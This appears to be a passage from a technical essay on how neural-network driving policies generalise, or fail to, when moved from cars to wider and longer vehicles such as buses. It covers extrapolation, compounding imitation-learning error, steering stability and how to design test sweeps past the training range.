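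Rocha and colleagues also identify when a straight continuation succeeds. A ReLU network trained on both sides of zero almost perfectly extends the function |x|, which consists of two straight lines that meet at zero. If a corner lies outside the training range, the network has no data to learn it from. On the street with parked cars described earlier, the switch from driving on to waiting is a similar sudden change, and it comes at a width of 2.55 metres, just beyond the widest training car.

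### Why a real network may do worse than the tangent

The error is 35 centimetres if the network has the right slope at exactly 3.4 metres. But the off-tracking curve steepens as the wheelbase grows, so a straight piece fitted to its last stretch will usually be too shallow. If the final piece meets the curve at 3.0 and 3.4 metres, the network predicts 1.21 metres of off-tracking for the bus.

Slope errors also add very little to the training loss. If the slope over the last 20 centimetres of the training range is wrong by 0.05, the prediction at the edge is off by 1 centimetre. At a wheelbase of 6 metres, the error grows to 14 centimetres, and the prediction can be too high or too low.

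A new corner can also appear outside the data. If a ReLU unit outputs zero for every training car, training leaves its random starting weights unchanged, and it may become active for the first time on the bus. Xu and colleagues observed nearly straight continuations, which suggests that such corners usually have a small effect.

A driving policy trained by reinforcement learning has a harder task than this network, because it learns about off-tracking only through penalties for collisions and road departures. The theorem of Xu and colleagues also applies less directly, because it describes an input whose values all grow in proportion, and replacing a car with a bus changes the vehicle's dimensions but not the road or traffic. A ReLU network's output must still eventually change linearly as those dimensions keep growing, but the theorem doesn't give how large the vehicle must be before this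 happens.

### Inputs outside the scale, and outputs that level off

Engineers usually rescale a network's inputs before training. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, the paper that introduced Gigaflow, scale their policy's own length and width to between −1 and 1. A common way to do this is

scaled value = 2 · (x − minimum) / (maximum − minimum) − 1

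If each input is scaled so that its training range runs from −1 to 1, a width of 2.6 metres becomes 1.2 when the training widths ran from 1.5 to 2.5 metres. A bus's 6-metre wheelbase becomes 6.2 when the training wheelbases ran from 2.4 to 3.4 metres, which is more than six times the largest value in training. The scaling loses no information, but an input that large can outweigh the other inputs to a unit or push the unit into a state it never reached in training.

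Some software clips inputs to the expected range, so the network receives the same input for the bus as for the longest training car. Even a network that had learned the formula perfectly would then predict 0.49 metres for the bus, an error of 1.12 metres caused by the clipping alone.

The output of a network with tanh or sigmoid units levels off even without clipping, because these units approach a fixed output as their input grows. Dakhmouche and Gorji prove that such a network with one input approaches a constant exponentially fast beyond its training interval. That constant can differ from the value at the edge of the data. When Rocha and colleagues fitted x² with sigmoid units, the output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the true value at the edge was 9.

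Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size, also limits the output. Ziomek and colleagues prove that one such layer keeps the average prediction of an infinitely wide network bounded, however extreme the input. They recommend it for safety, for example to avoid sending an enormous voltage to a robot arm. For the bus, a bounded output could be worse than straight-line extrapolation, because the correct off-tracking keeps rising with vehicle size.

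Cusumano-Towner and colleagues avoid the problem for some vehicles. Their training vehicles are at most 7 metres long, so at test time they represent larger ones as several smaller boxes, such as two for a semi-truck and its trailer. This is practical for surrounding traffic but less useful for the ego vehicle, for which the policy has only one length input and one width input.

### When width stands in for wheelbase

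In many fleets, wider cars are also longer. Suppose the wheelbases of the training cars rise steadily from 2.4 to 3.4 metres as their widths rise from 1.6 to 2.4 metres. A network that receives both measurements can predict off-tracking correctly for every training car from width alone, even though width doesn't appear in the formula. The bus is 2.55 metres wide, only slightly wider than the widest training car, so this network would predict off-tracking of 0.55 metres. A network that relied equally on the two scaled inputs would predict 0.90 metres if it extrapolated linearly.

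Networks sometimes rely on only one of two equally informative features. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues in which each example joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half identified the class. The networks' answers depended entirely on the digit, and using larger networks or combining several didn't change this. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) found the same reliance on digits in a ReLU network, but changing the activation function could shift it towards either half. These experiments don't predict whether a driving policy would use width or wheelbase, because those are both single numbers, whereas a digit is much simpler than a photograph.

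Gigaflow's simulator links dimensions even more strictly, setting every wheelbase to 0.6 times the vehicle's length. A 7-metre vehicle always has a 4.2-metre wheelbase and off-tracks by 0.76 metres in the 12-metre turn. A real 7-metre vehicle with a 4.7-metre wheelbase would off-track by 0.96 metres, but the policy was never trained on vehicles of the same length with different wheelbases. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) calls this kind of case hyperpolation, because all the training pairs of length and wheelbase lie on one line and the real vehicle is not on that line, however far it is extended.

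### Size inputs that rarely matter

A policy may also learn to ignore its size because size often makes no difference to the correct action, as on a broad highway. *Connect the Dots* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, analyses a minimal version of this problem with two contexts and two actions. It proves that a basic reinforcement learning algorithm learns to use the context if the training tasks are sufficiently balanced. If one action is correct too often, the policy learns to favour it in both contexts. By the same logic, if it is correct to keep driving in 98% of encounters on narrow streets, a policy that always keeps driving loses little reward in training.

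Gigaflow's training method may partly counteract this. It discards about 80% of the driving steps and keeps those in which the chosen action turned out clearly better or worse than expected. That should raise the share of tight gaps and near-collisions in the steps it trains on, where width matters most.

If the vehicle's size never changes in training, the size input acts as a constant. Training doesn't steer its weight toward a sensible value, because other constants in the network can compensate for whatever it adds. A new size then changes the output by an essentially arbitrary amount. Xu and colleagues found large errors even on linear functions when one input had stayed fixed during training.

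### The objection that everything is extrapolation

Leaving the training range may seem less alarming if networks do it all the time. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) counts a test point as interpolation only if it lies inside the convex hull of the training points. If the training points are spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only when there are more than about 2^(d/2) / d of them, or about 11 trillion for 100 dimensions.

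Balestriero and colleagues found the same trend in real images. When they used 10 randomly chosen features from a trained network, 90% of test images from ImageNet, a large photo collection, fell inside the hull of the training images. With 30 features, only 1% did. Image classifiers still work well, so the researchers conclude that extrapolation, defined as falling outside the hull, is a poor guide to performance.

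Driving policies have enough inputs for the argument to apply. Gigaflow's policy receives up to 80 points along nearby lanes, 80 along the road edges and data on 20 other road users. By the hull definition, almost every moment of a normal drive is extrapolation, even in a normal car.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies that networks compress their inputs into far fewer dimensions, and that most test points lie inside the convex hull of the training data in that smaller space. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses a similar dispute and concludes that both sides are probably right, because they measure distance from the data in different spaces.

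Even if Balestriero and colleagues are right, the bus is a separate problem. Their test images came from the same collections as their training images, so accuracy on held-out images already measures how well a network handles that kind of novelty. But held-out drives in cars with wheelbases up to 3.4 metres don't measure how well a network handles a 6-metre wheelbase. The off-tracking network also had only one input, so high dimensionality did not cause its 35-centimetre error.

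How well a network extrapolates also depends on which input leaves its training range. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that networks can extrapolate accurately on certain smooth functions of many variables, and can extrapolate further in the variables along which the function is smoothest. Small changes in the colour of the road surface might be harmless to a policy for a similar reason. In a tight turn, however, the correct path depends heavily and nonlinearly on wheelbase.

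A policy that drives from camera images faces a further change, because the view from a bus differs from the view from a car in thousands of pixels. Kang, Setlur and colleagues studied networks with high-dimensional inputs on eight datasets in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023). As the inputs became less familiar, the outputs often drifted towards a constant close to the best single guess for the training data. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals inside the network, so its fixed bias terms determined the output. For off-tracking, the best single guess is the average over the training cars, 0.36 metres, which is 1.25 metres too low for the bus. Rocha and colleagues consider such an answer more dangerous in some respects than a wildly wrong one, because it looks plausible.

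Kang and colleagues suggest using this tendency by designing the training so that the default output is cautious. In their tests, a classifier could abstain when a wrong answer would be heavily penalized. A driving policy trained mostly on uneventful roads would by default keep driving like an average car, which is less helpful.

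## Why extrapolation in control differs from extrapolation in perception

If a network underestimates a bus's off-tracking by 35 centimetres, it has made a single error, which has no effect until someone uses the prediction. A driving policy acts on its outputs many times a second, and each action moves the vehicle. The correct action can also depend on what has changed since training, in this case the vehicle's size, which is rarely true of the correct label in image recognition.

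### Changes that should alter the answer

An image classifier should label a lorry the same way at noon and at dusk, so training it to be insensitive to lighting usually helps. Training a controller to be insensitive to vehicle size would cause steering errors, because the correct steering angle depends on the wheelbase. In a turn of 12-metre radius, a vehicle with a 2.9-metre wheelbase needs 14 degrees of steering and one with a 6-metre wheelbase needs 30, so a network that gives the same answer for both is wrong for at least one of them.

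Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for robot arms in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*. They class a change of lighting with the same robot as domain shift and treat a change of body separately. Even if the goal is still "lift the cup", a hand with a different number of fingers may need a different grasp.

Some standard remedies for domain shift do harm when the correct answer differs between domains. In unsupervised domain adaptation, engineers have labelled examples from a source setting but only unlabelled inputs from a target setting. A popular method trains the network until its internal features have the same distribution in both settings, in the hope that what works on the source will work on the target.

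*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a small counterexample to the idea that matching source and target features is enough for a rule to transfer. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0, and the correct answer is "yes" above −0.5. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the correct answer is "yes" below 1.5. A single rule, "yes" between −0.5 and 1.5, is right for both. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input spreads both sets evenly between 0 and 1, so the features match perfectly. But values above 0.5 then need "yes" in the source and "no" in the target, and values below 0.5 need the reverse. Any rule based on these features is therefore wrong in exactly one of the two settings for each value, so its two error rates add up to 100%.

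Matching a network's features across vehicle sizes can cause errors when the correct action differs in frequency between the vehicles. Suppose that on narrow streets a car should wait for oncoming traffic in 10% of encounters and a lorry in 50%. If the network's features have the same distribution in both vehicles, it waits equally often in both. A network that makes no mistakes in the car then waits in 10% of the lorry's encounters, so it is wrong in at least 40% of them. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) gives a general bound that is weaker in this example but also covers features that match only partly. When the correct answers differ in frequency, the minimum combined error rises as the features match better. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) attributes part of the harm to information that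 the network discards to make the features match, and gives cases where training on the source data without matching works better.

Invariance is still useful if engineers limit it to features that shouldn't affect control. *Driving Policy Transfer via Modularity and Abstraction* (Müller et al., 2018) describes a system with three parts. One network reduces the camera image to "road" and "not road", which removes texture, lighting and weather. A second network uses that map to predict two waypoints, 5 and 20 metres ahead. A PID controller, which responds to the current error, its running total and its rate of change, then steers towards the nearer waypoint. The second network was trained in the CARLA simulator and used on a one-fifth-scale truck on two continents without fine-tuning.

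The controller compensated for the truck's different response to steering. It could not have compensated for a longer body, because the waypoints don't depend on the vehicle's size. A bus that followed a car's waypoints accurately could still put its rear wheels over the kerb.

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists as an open question which differences between robot bodies can be handled through calibration and control, and which need new behaviour. For road vehicles, part of the answer follows from geometry. A controller can often compensate for a different steering response, but a larger vehicle needs a different path to leave room for its rear wheels, and a different decision when a gap is too narrow for it.

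### Errors that change the next observation

A driving policy's errors change what it observes next, whereas a classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next photograph. If the policy steers slightly wrong, its next observation comes from a slightly different place, which the expert's recordings may not include.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how badly this can go. With T decisions in a drive, their bound is

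J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J(π) is the learned policy's expected total cost and J(π*) is the expert's, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. ε is the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert encounters.

A one-minute drive with ten decisions a second has T = 600 steps. Suppose the error rate ε is 1 in 10,000. A classifier with that error rate would make an expected 0.06 mistakes on 600 separate images. A driving policy with the same rate has about a 6% chance of making at least one mistake during the drive. If the first mistake comes halfway through on average and every later step is then also a mistake, the expected number of mistakes is about 18. The upper bound is 36, and doubling the length of the drive quadruples it.

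*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that the bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the extra cost grows with the square of T. But this is a worst case that includes problems where one mistake is never corrected, and a car that drifts 5 centimetres off its line is usually easy to bring back.

The bound also assumes that the expert and the policy drive the same vehicle, so a value of ε measured in cars does not predict ε for a bus. Applying the theorem to a bus would require an expert bus driver and a count of how often the policy disagrees with that driver. A larger vehicle can make errors both more common and harder to recover from.

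*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the quadratic growth can sometimes be avoided without new data. If the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, one network handles every time step, and training minimises the logarithmic loss, the performance gap between the learned policy and the expert grows only in proportion to the number of time steps, T. The analysis assumes that the network can represent the expert exactly.

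### Correcting the policy's own mistakes

The usual remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced. The expert drives first, and the engineers train a policy on the recording. Then the policy drives, and the expert supplies the action it would have taken in each situation the policy reaches. The engineers add these situations and actions to the data, train a new policy on all the data so far, and repeat the process. They keep the policy that does best in validation.

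For a policy trained in this way, the relevant bound is

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

Here ε is the error rate in situations the policy itself gets into, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can always recover at a cost of at most 10 steps, the extra cost in the one-minute drive is at most 0.6 steps instead of 36, for the same ε. DAgger approaches this guarantee after enough rounds, under some technical conditions on the loss. If a mistake can't be undone, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

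Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. The policy was a linear function of a 25 × 19-pixel image and steered five times a second. Training on more laps by the human expert didn't reduce the kart's falls, because the laps were all alike and contained few recoveries. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, the kart still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds of training, but with DAgger it stopped falling after 15 rounds of one lap each.

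Corrections help modern driving networks too. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and tested it in 433 scenes reconstructed from real drives. A scene scored zero if the car caused a collision, left the road or strayed at least 4 metres from its route. The original model scored zero in 247 scenes. Training on recorded human driving, along with a new input for the route, cut this to 91, and corrections on the policy's own drives cut it to 35. The corrections covered only the path, not braking, and the number of at-fault front collisions stayed at 15.

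*RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) used a similar approach on SimLingo, a camera-based driving model. SimLingo's training data contained few near-collisions, yet collisions accounted for about 80% of its failed routes on one benchmark. Training on an expert's corrections raised its success rate in unfamiliar scenarios from 55% to 63%, and its driving score on long routes from 22 to 45. Some of the expert's plans still ended in a collision, so *RoG-DAgger* simulated each correction with the bicycle model before using it.

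None of this makes corrections transferable to a larger vehicle. A recovery path that works for a car in Zhong and colleagues' simulation may be impossible for a bus with twice the wheelbase. Gao and colleagues penalise planned paths that bring the car's body within 30 centimetres of a road edge, and a wider vehicle would come that close on some paths that are acceptable for the car. To teach a policy how to recover in a bus, the expert has to correct it in a bus, or at least in an accurate simulation of one.

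### Whether an error shrinks or grows

A simple recursion shows why some errors stay small while others run away. Let e(t) be the vehicle's sideways distance from its intended path at step t, starting from zero, with

e(t+1) = a · e(t) + 0.02 m

Every step adds a new error of 2 centimetres. The policy and vehicle together multiply the existing error by the factor a.

| a | After 10 steps | After 30 steps | After 60 steps |
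|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.13 m | 0.19 m | 0.20 m |
| 1 | 0.20 m | 0.60 m | 1.20 m |
| 1.05 | 0.25 m | 1.33 m | 7.07 m |

With a = 0.9, the error settles at 0.20 metres, because the 10% that the policy removes at each step then equals the 2 centimetres that the step adds. A 2.6-metre-wide vehicle in a 3-metre gap has only that much room on each side. With a = 1.05, the error passes 1.3 metres after 30 steps and keeps growing. After 10 steps, the errors in the three cases are still within 12 centimetres of each other, so a short test could miss the difference.

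A test on recorded data measures roughly the fresh error, which is the same in every row, but it doesn't measure a. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, makes this point for robots whose policy sends target positions to a lower-level controller. His bound on failure multiplies the policy's validation error by how much the controller amplifies errors, so ranking controller settings by validation error alone can put them in the wrong order. In his basic model, a stiffer controller increases the spread of position errors and more damping reduces it.

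Wheelbase affects a through the bicycle model, in which the vehicle turns at a rate of v · tan(δ) / L. Suppose a policy sees that the vehicle points slightly away from the road's direction and steers back by k degrees for each degree of error. For small angles and time steps of length Δt, the heading error follows the same kind of recursion, with

a = 1 − k · v · Δt / L

At 10 metres per second, with ten decisions a second and k = 0.29, a car with a 2.9-metre wheelbase has a = 0.9, meaning that 90% of its heading error remains after each step. The same policy on a bus with a 6-metre wheelbase has a = 0.95. If each step adds 0.2 degrees of heading error, the car's error settles at 2 degrees and the bus's at 4.1 degrees. At 4.1 degrees, the 12-metre vehicle that needed a 2.92-metre gap at 2 degrees would need almost 3.4 metres.

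So a longer wheelbase makes this policy's corrections weaker, but it doesn't make the error grow without limit. A slow steering response can. A vehicle has to turn before it can move sideways, and if the wheels also respond late, the policy is still steering left when it should already be straightening up. Suppose the policy steers back by k₁ radians for each metre of sideways error and k₂ radians for each radian of heading error, and the wheels follow its commands with a lag of τ seconds. For small errors, the bicycle model is stable only if

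k₂ > τ · v · k₁

With k₁ = 0.1, k₂ = 0.5 and a speed of 15 metres per second, the lag has to be shorter than 0.33 seconds for the steering to be stable. In a car with a 2.9-metre wheelbase and a lag of 0.2 seconds, side-to-side swings halve every 1.6 seconds. In a bus with a 6-metre wheelbase and a lag of 0.4 seconds, they double every 9 seconds. The limit on the lag doesn't depend on the wheelbase, so a car with the bus's lag would be unstable too.

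A reversing trailer is unstable unless someone keeps correcting it, even if the steering responds instantly. If the trailer's axle is 8 metres behind the hitch, the angle between tractor and trailer shrinks by about 5% every 40 centimetres when the tractor drives straight ahead, and grows by about 5% over the same distance when it reverses in a straight line (last row of the table). If the axle is only 3 metres behind the hitch, the angle grows by about 14% when reversing the same distance. The longer trailer is easier to reverse in this respect, because the driver has more time to react.

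### Imitation with continuous actions

The bounds on imitation are hard to apply to steering because steering angles are continuous. In the bound of Ross and Bagnell, ε counts every action that differs from the expert's, so a network that steers 3.01 degrees where the expert steers 3.00 has made an error. Since the network will hardly ever match the angle exactly, ε is close to 1 and the bound is useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that the analysis of Foster and colleagues has the same weakness when the expert is deterministic and actions are continuous, because a learner can get arbitrarily close to such an expert without ever matching it.

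Their main theorem is more worrying. They consider systems in which disturbances die away by themselves, with smooth experts that keep them stable. Even so, for some such systems any smooth, deterministic imitator has an error in use of at least a constant times

1.05ᴴ · εₙ

until it reaches a ceiling. H is the number of steps, and εₙ is the size of error that is achievable on the expert's own data from n demonstrations. Over 100 steps, 1.05ᴴ is about 131. The result holds whatever the training method, provided that the learner only has the expert's recordings.

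The proof uses two systems that look identical in the recordings. The expert never makes an error in a certain direction, so the recordings don't show how to respond to one. If g is the imitator's response, then with one choice of constants, each step multiplies such an error by 1.5 + g in the first system and by g − 0.875 in the second. The first is stable only if g is between −2.5 and −0.5, and the second only if g is between −0.125 and 1.875. No value of g stabilizes both, and the best compromise lets the error grow by 19% per step in either system.

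Moving a policy from cars to a bus poses a similar problem, because recordings from cars don't show which corrections keep a bus stable. But Simchowitz and colleagues built their two systems for the proof, and nobody has shown that a car and a bus form such a pair. If the learner knew the dynamics, it could in principle avoid the exponential growth by restricting itself to policies that keep the system stable. Engineers usually know at least the wheelbase of a new vehicle.

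Simchowitz and colleagues also describe ways to avoid exponential error growth without knowing the dynamics. Ordinary imitation avoids it if the recordings are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. Müller and colleagues did something similar by adding noise to the controls in about 20% of their training data, so that the recordings included recoveries. Another option is action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time. In simulations of the hard example, chunking avoided the exponential growth, while ordinary imitation made larger errors in use as training went on, even though its validation loss fell. If the system itself is unstable, however, in some cases no method that relies on recordings alone can avoid exponential growth. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) describes a related risk for policies that output actions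 as discrete tokens, whose deviations can add up without limit if there is not enough stability.

Compounding error may not explain every failure that researchers blame on it. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) trained policies for two simulated robot-arm tasks with a constant supply of fresh demonstrations. Policies that chose one action at a time almost always failed, while policies that chose 25 at a time worked. This may not be because fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to build up. In an earlier experiment that Park and Levine cite, a policy that chose every action separately, but from an older observation, did as well as one that chose several actions at a time. These results come from robot arms, and it isn't clear how far they apply to driving.

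### Where feedback makes control more forgiving

Closed-loop control can also mask errors that would ruin a single prediction. Suppose a policy steers a bus with a 6-metre wheelbase through a gentle bend with a 200-metre radius as if it were a car with a 2.9-metre wheelbase. It steers about 0.9 degrees too little. Without feedback, the bus would drift towards the outside of the bend and leave the road. If the policy also steers back by 0.1 radians for each metre of sideways error, the bus settles about 16 centimetres outside its intended line. A controller that also responds to the running total of the error, as the PID controller of Müller and colleagues does, can remove this remaining offset.

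In the turn of 12-metre radius, the steering is 16 degrees short, and the same feedback would make up the difference only once the bus was almost 3 metres off its path and already out of its lane. Whether control is more forgiving than perception therefore depends on the size of the error and the room to correct it.

Feedback can correct only errors that the policy can observe. A policy can measure its distance from the lane centre and correct it without being given the vehicle's wheelbase. But if it plans its path for a body 10 centimetres narrower than the real one, the vehicle can follow that path perfectly and still scrape a parked car. Better steering also does not help a lorry that has already entered a street when it should have waited before entering.

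### A larger vehicle also moves the cameras

Cameras usually sit higher on a bus than on a car, so perception and control go wrong together. A policy that judges distance from where the road appears in the image depends on the height of the camera it was trained with. Suppose that camera was 1.5 metres above the road and the new one is at 3 metres, with the same lens and angle. A point on the road 20 metres ahead now appears where a point 10 metres ahead used to appear. The policy also halves sideways distances, so when the bus is 1 metre from its line, the policy estimates 50 centimetres. It then corrects half as strongly as it should, and on the gentle bend the bus settles 31 centimetres off its line instead of 16.

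An ideal network would correct for the change in viewpoint, since the road has not moved, and adjust its output for the change in wheelbase. Training it to ignore the camera's position is reasonable if it also receives the vehicle's dimensions. Without them, the camera's height might be the only indication that the vehicle is long, and the training would remove that information.

Azevedo, Sabatini and colleagues (2026) tested the camera part of this problem in *Towards Zero-Shot Transfer Across Embodiments For Driving VLAs*. A VLA, or vision-language-action model, is a network pretrained on images and text, then trained to output actions. Theirs had about 2 billion parameters. It took three front-facing camera images and the vehicle's recent motion as input, and output a planned path as text. They trained it on one to three public driving datasets, each with its own camera arrangement, and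 tested it on datasets whose arrangements were not in its training data.

The study also tried an extra training task, BEV-Forcing, in which the network's image features had to yield an overhead map of the surrounding vehicles. A separate model supplied the maps, and the task is used only in training, not when the network drives. On KITScenes LongTail, one of the unfamiliar datasets, planned paths were scored against several paths that people had rated, with higher scores better.

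| Training data | Test data | Without overhead maps | With overhead maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| WOD-E2E | validation set | 3.90 | 4.64 |
| WOD-E2E, NAVSIM and nuScenes-QA | validation set | 5.13 | 4.84 |
| WOD-E2E and NAVSIM | test set | 4.62 | 5.15 |

The overhead maps helped when the network had trained on one or two camera arrangements, but not when it had trained on three. On 1,000 clips from another unfamiliar dataset, the maps reduced the average distance between the planned and recorded paths by 10.1% for the network trained on WOD-E2E alone. Giving the network the camera's calibration, or distorting the training images for variety, improved transfer to those clips only when combined with the overhead maps.

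Azevedo and colleagues define an embodiment as the sensor rig on the vehicle, so their study tests a change of cameras, not a larger vehicle. A network could do well on all of these tests and still turn a bus as if it were a car. The study doesn't fully isolate the effect of the cameras either, because the datasets also differ in their roads and traffic, and adding a dataset increases the amount of training data as well as its variety.

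When a test compares planned paths with recordings, a policy's errors never move the vehicle, and models can rank differently once they do. In a comparison by Gao and colleagues, a model called DrivoR had the best score on NAVSIM's recorded drives, with 93.7 against 88.5 for Lao Siji. In the closed-loop simulator, where the model's driving moves the vehicle, DrivoR scored 0.35 out of 1 and Lao Siji scored 0.91, although only Lao Siji had trained in that simulator.

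## How to measure failure on larger vehicles

To test a policy on vehicles wider than any it was trained on, a tester can widen the vehicle in small steps and count the failed drives at each width. Interpreting the counts is harder, because a wider vehicle is more difficult to drive and any policy would fail somewhat more often.

### A sweep past the training limit

The test needs the same roads, traffic and starting positions for every vehicle. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) is a CARLA benchmark built on this principle. It has 100 pairs of routes. The two routes in each pair share the same place and traffic, but the second changes one thing, such as the type of obstacle. The benchmark does not vary the vehicle, but a tester can use the same design by keeping the route and changing the vehicle's width.

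Suppose engineers have trained a policy on vehicles 1.5 to 2.5 metres wide. The tester runs it at widths from 1.5 to 3 metres in 5-centimetre steps, changing only the ego vehicle. A plot of failures against width, with a line at 2.5 metres, then shows how failures change past the training limit. The steps have to be small because failures can change abruptly. In *Contextualize Me*, Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) altered a simulated pendulum and found that performance changed smoothly with its length but abruptly at about 70% of its normal maximum speed.

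An average over all widths would hide the shape of this curve. If a policy fails in 2% of drives at widths from 1.5 to 2.5 metres and in 20% from 2.5 to 2.75 metres, its average failure rate is only 5.6%. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (2023) uses such an average and acknowledges that it includes the training contexts. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) reports separate averages for the training contexts, new contexts inside the training range and contexts outside it. The results for new contexts inside the range show whether a policy has learned to drive only the particular vehicles it trained on.

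Engineers should also repeat the training with several random seeds, since policies that perform similarly within the training range can differ outside it. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* used 10 training runs and 20 test episodes per run for each context value. Grooten and colleagues used three runs per method in their racing simulator, where one run takes about six days.

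Starting conditions can also affect whether a model passes a turn. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested driving models on turns in simulators built from real recordings. In one simulator, the models drove each turn from eight starts, which differed in sideways position (by up to half a metre), heading (up to 3 degrees), speed (up to 1 metre per second) or distance from the junction. Most models had mixed results on 23–41% of the turns, passing from some starts and failing from others. A tester who used only one start per turn could therefore mistake an effect of the start for an effect of vehicle width. Each start also has to leave room for the widest vehicle being tested.

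The tester should then vary length, wheelbase and mass in the same way, one at a time. A 6-metre wheelbase doesn't fit in a 4.7-metre car, so to isolate the effect of wheelbase, the tester has to compare vehicles with equally long bodies. In a simulator that ties wheelbase to length, as Gigaflow's does, the tester has to remove that link first.

Testers need to try combinations of changes because two changes that are harmless separately can cause a failure together. A vehicle 2.5 metres wide and 5 metres long, pointing 2 degrees off straight, fits through a 2.9-metre gap. It still fits if it is widened to 2.65 metres or lengthened to 9 metres, but with both changes it needs 2.96 metres. The effects of two changes can also cancel out, as Benjamins and colleagues suspect of gravity and pole length in a pole-balancing task. Ten values for each of four properties give 10,000 combinations, so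 a tester will usually have to test only a sample.

### Added difficulty and the extrapolation gap

As the 2.9-metre gap showed, a wider vehicle can hit things more often even when the policy steers just as accurately. To separate this effect from a failure to generalise, engineers can train a specialist policy on the wider vehicle and test it on the same routes. The figures in this example are invented:

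| Failed drives | Inside the training range | On a wider vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Policy under test | 2% | 20% |
| Specialists | 2% | 12% |

The policy's failure rate rises by 18 percentage points on the wider vehicle. The specialists' failure rate rises by 10 points, which is the added difficulty of the wider vehicle. The remaining 8 points are the extrapolation gap, which is the difference between the policy's failure rate and the specialist's on that vehicle.

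These two parts add up to the whole rise only because the policy and the specialists do equally well inside the range. In general,

rise = added difficulty + extrapolation gap − gap inside the range

If the policy had failed in 5% of drives inside the range, its failure rate would have risen by 10 + 8 − 3 = 15 points outside it. The policy would already have been 3 points worse than the specialists inside the range, so leaving the range would account for only 5 points of the 8-point gap.

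A policy can lag behind specialists even in contexts it was trained on. Benjamins and colleagues trained one agent to balance poles of 64 different lengths, without giving it the length, and trained a specialist for each length. On those lengths, the general agent finished around 40% fewer episodes than the specialists. A tester who measured the gap only on longer poles might have attributed all of it to extrapolation.

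A poorly trained specialist also distorts the split, making the policy look better than it is. Benjamins and colleagues use specialists to approximate the best possible performance, but warn that a specialist may fall short of it. In the invented example, if more training cut the specialist's failures on the wider vehicle from 12% to 8%, the added difficulty would be 6 points and the extrapolation gap 12.

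Some reference drivers are easier to obtain than a specialist, but comparisons with them measure different things. Grooten and colleagues divided each lap time by that of the game's built-in driver in the same car. This removes the effect of a slow car, but the built-in driver follows a preset line and may handle an unusual car badly. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context* compares its policies with an agent trained only on the default context. That agent is also tested outside its training range, so the comparison shows whether varied training helps, but not how close the policy comes to a specialist.

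Some routes may be impossible for the wider vehicle, and a geometric planner can help identify them. It takes the exact map and the vehicle's dimensions and searches for a path the vehicle can steer without touching anything. Gerstenecker and colleagues did a similar check using a rule-based driver with access to the simulator's internal data. The driver completed 95% of their altered routes without an infraction, so nearly all of them were possible.

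If the planner finds a path, the vehicle fits, although traffic may still block the way. Failing to find a path is weaker evidence that the vehicle doesn't fit, because a planner that searches a coarse grid of positions can miss a tight manoeuvre. Suppose a thorough search shows that 5 in every 100 routes are impossible for the wider vehicle in the example. The policy then fails on 15 of the other 95 routes and the specialist fails on 7. Half of the added difficulty came from routes that no driver could complete, but the policy still fails on 8 more routes than the specialist. On the impossible routes, the tester can instead check whether the vehicle stops before it gets stuck.

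Recorded human drives are a less suitable standard because they were recorded in a car, and a bus on the same path might mount the kerb. Still, in the tests by Gao and colleagues, these drives passed 88–100% of the turns, far more than most models did.

### What each measure of failure hides

| Measure | What it can hide |
|---|---|
| Collision rate | Vehicles that avoid collisions by not moving |
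| Off-road rate | Collisions with vehicles on the road |
| Minimum clearance | How fast the vehicle passed, and whether it finished |
| Route completion | Collisions along the way |
| CARLA driving score | Which kind of failure lowered the score |

A policy can have a low collision rate because it hardly drives. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov, 2019) tested policies on a highway merge with faster or denser traffic than in training. At the most cautious setting, the policy collided in at most 1% of trials but completed the merge in only 1–7%. A policy driving a 2.6-metre-wide vehicle would produce similar figures if it stopped in front of every gap.

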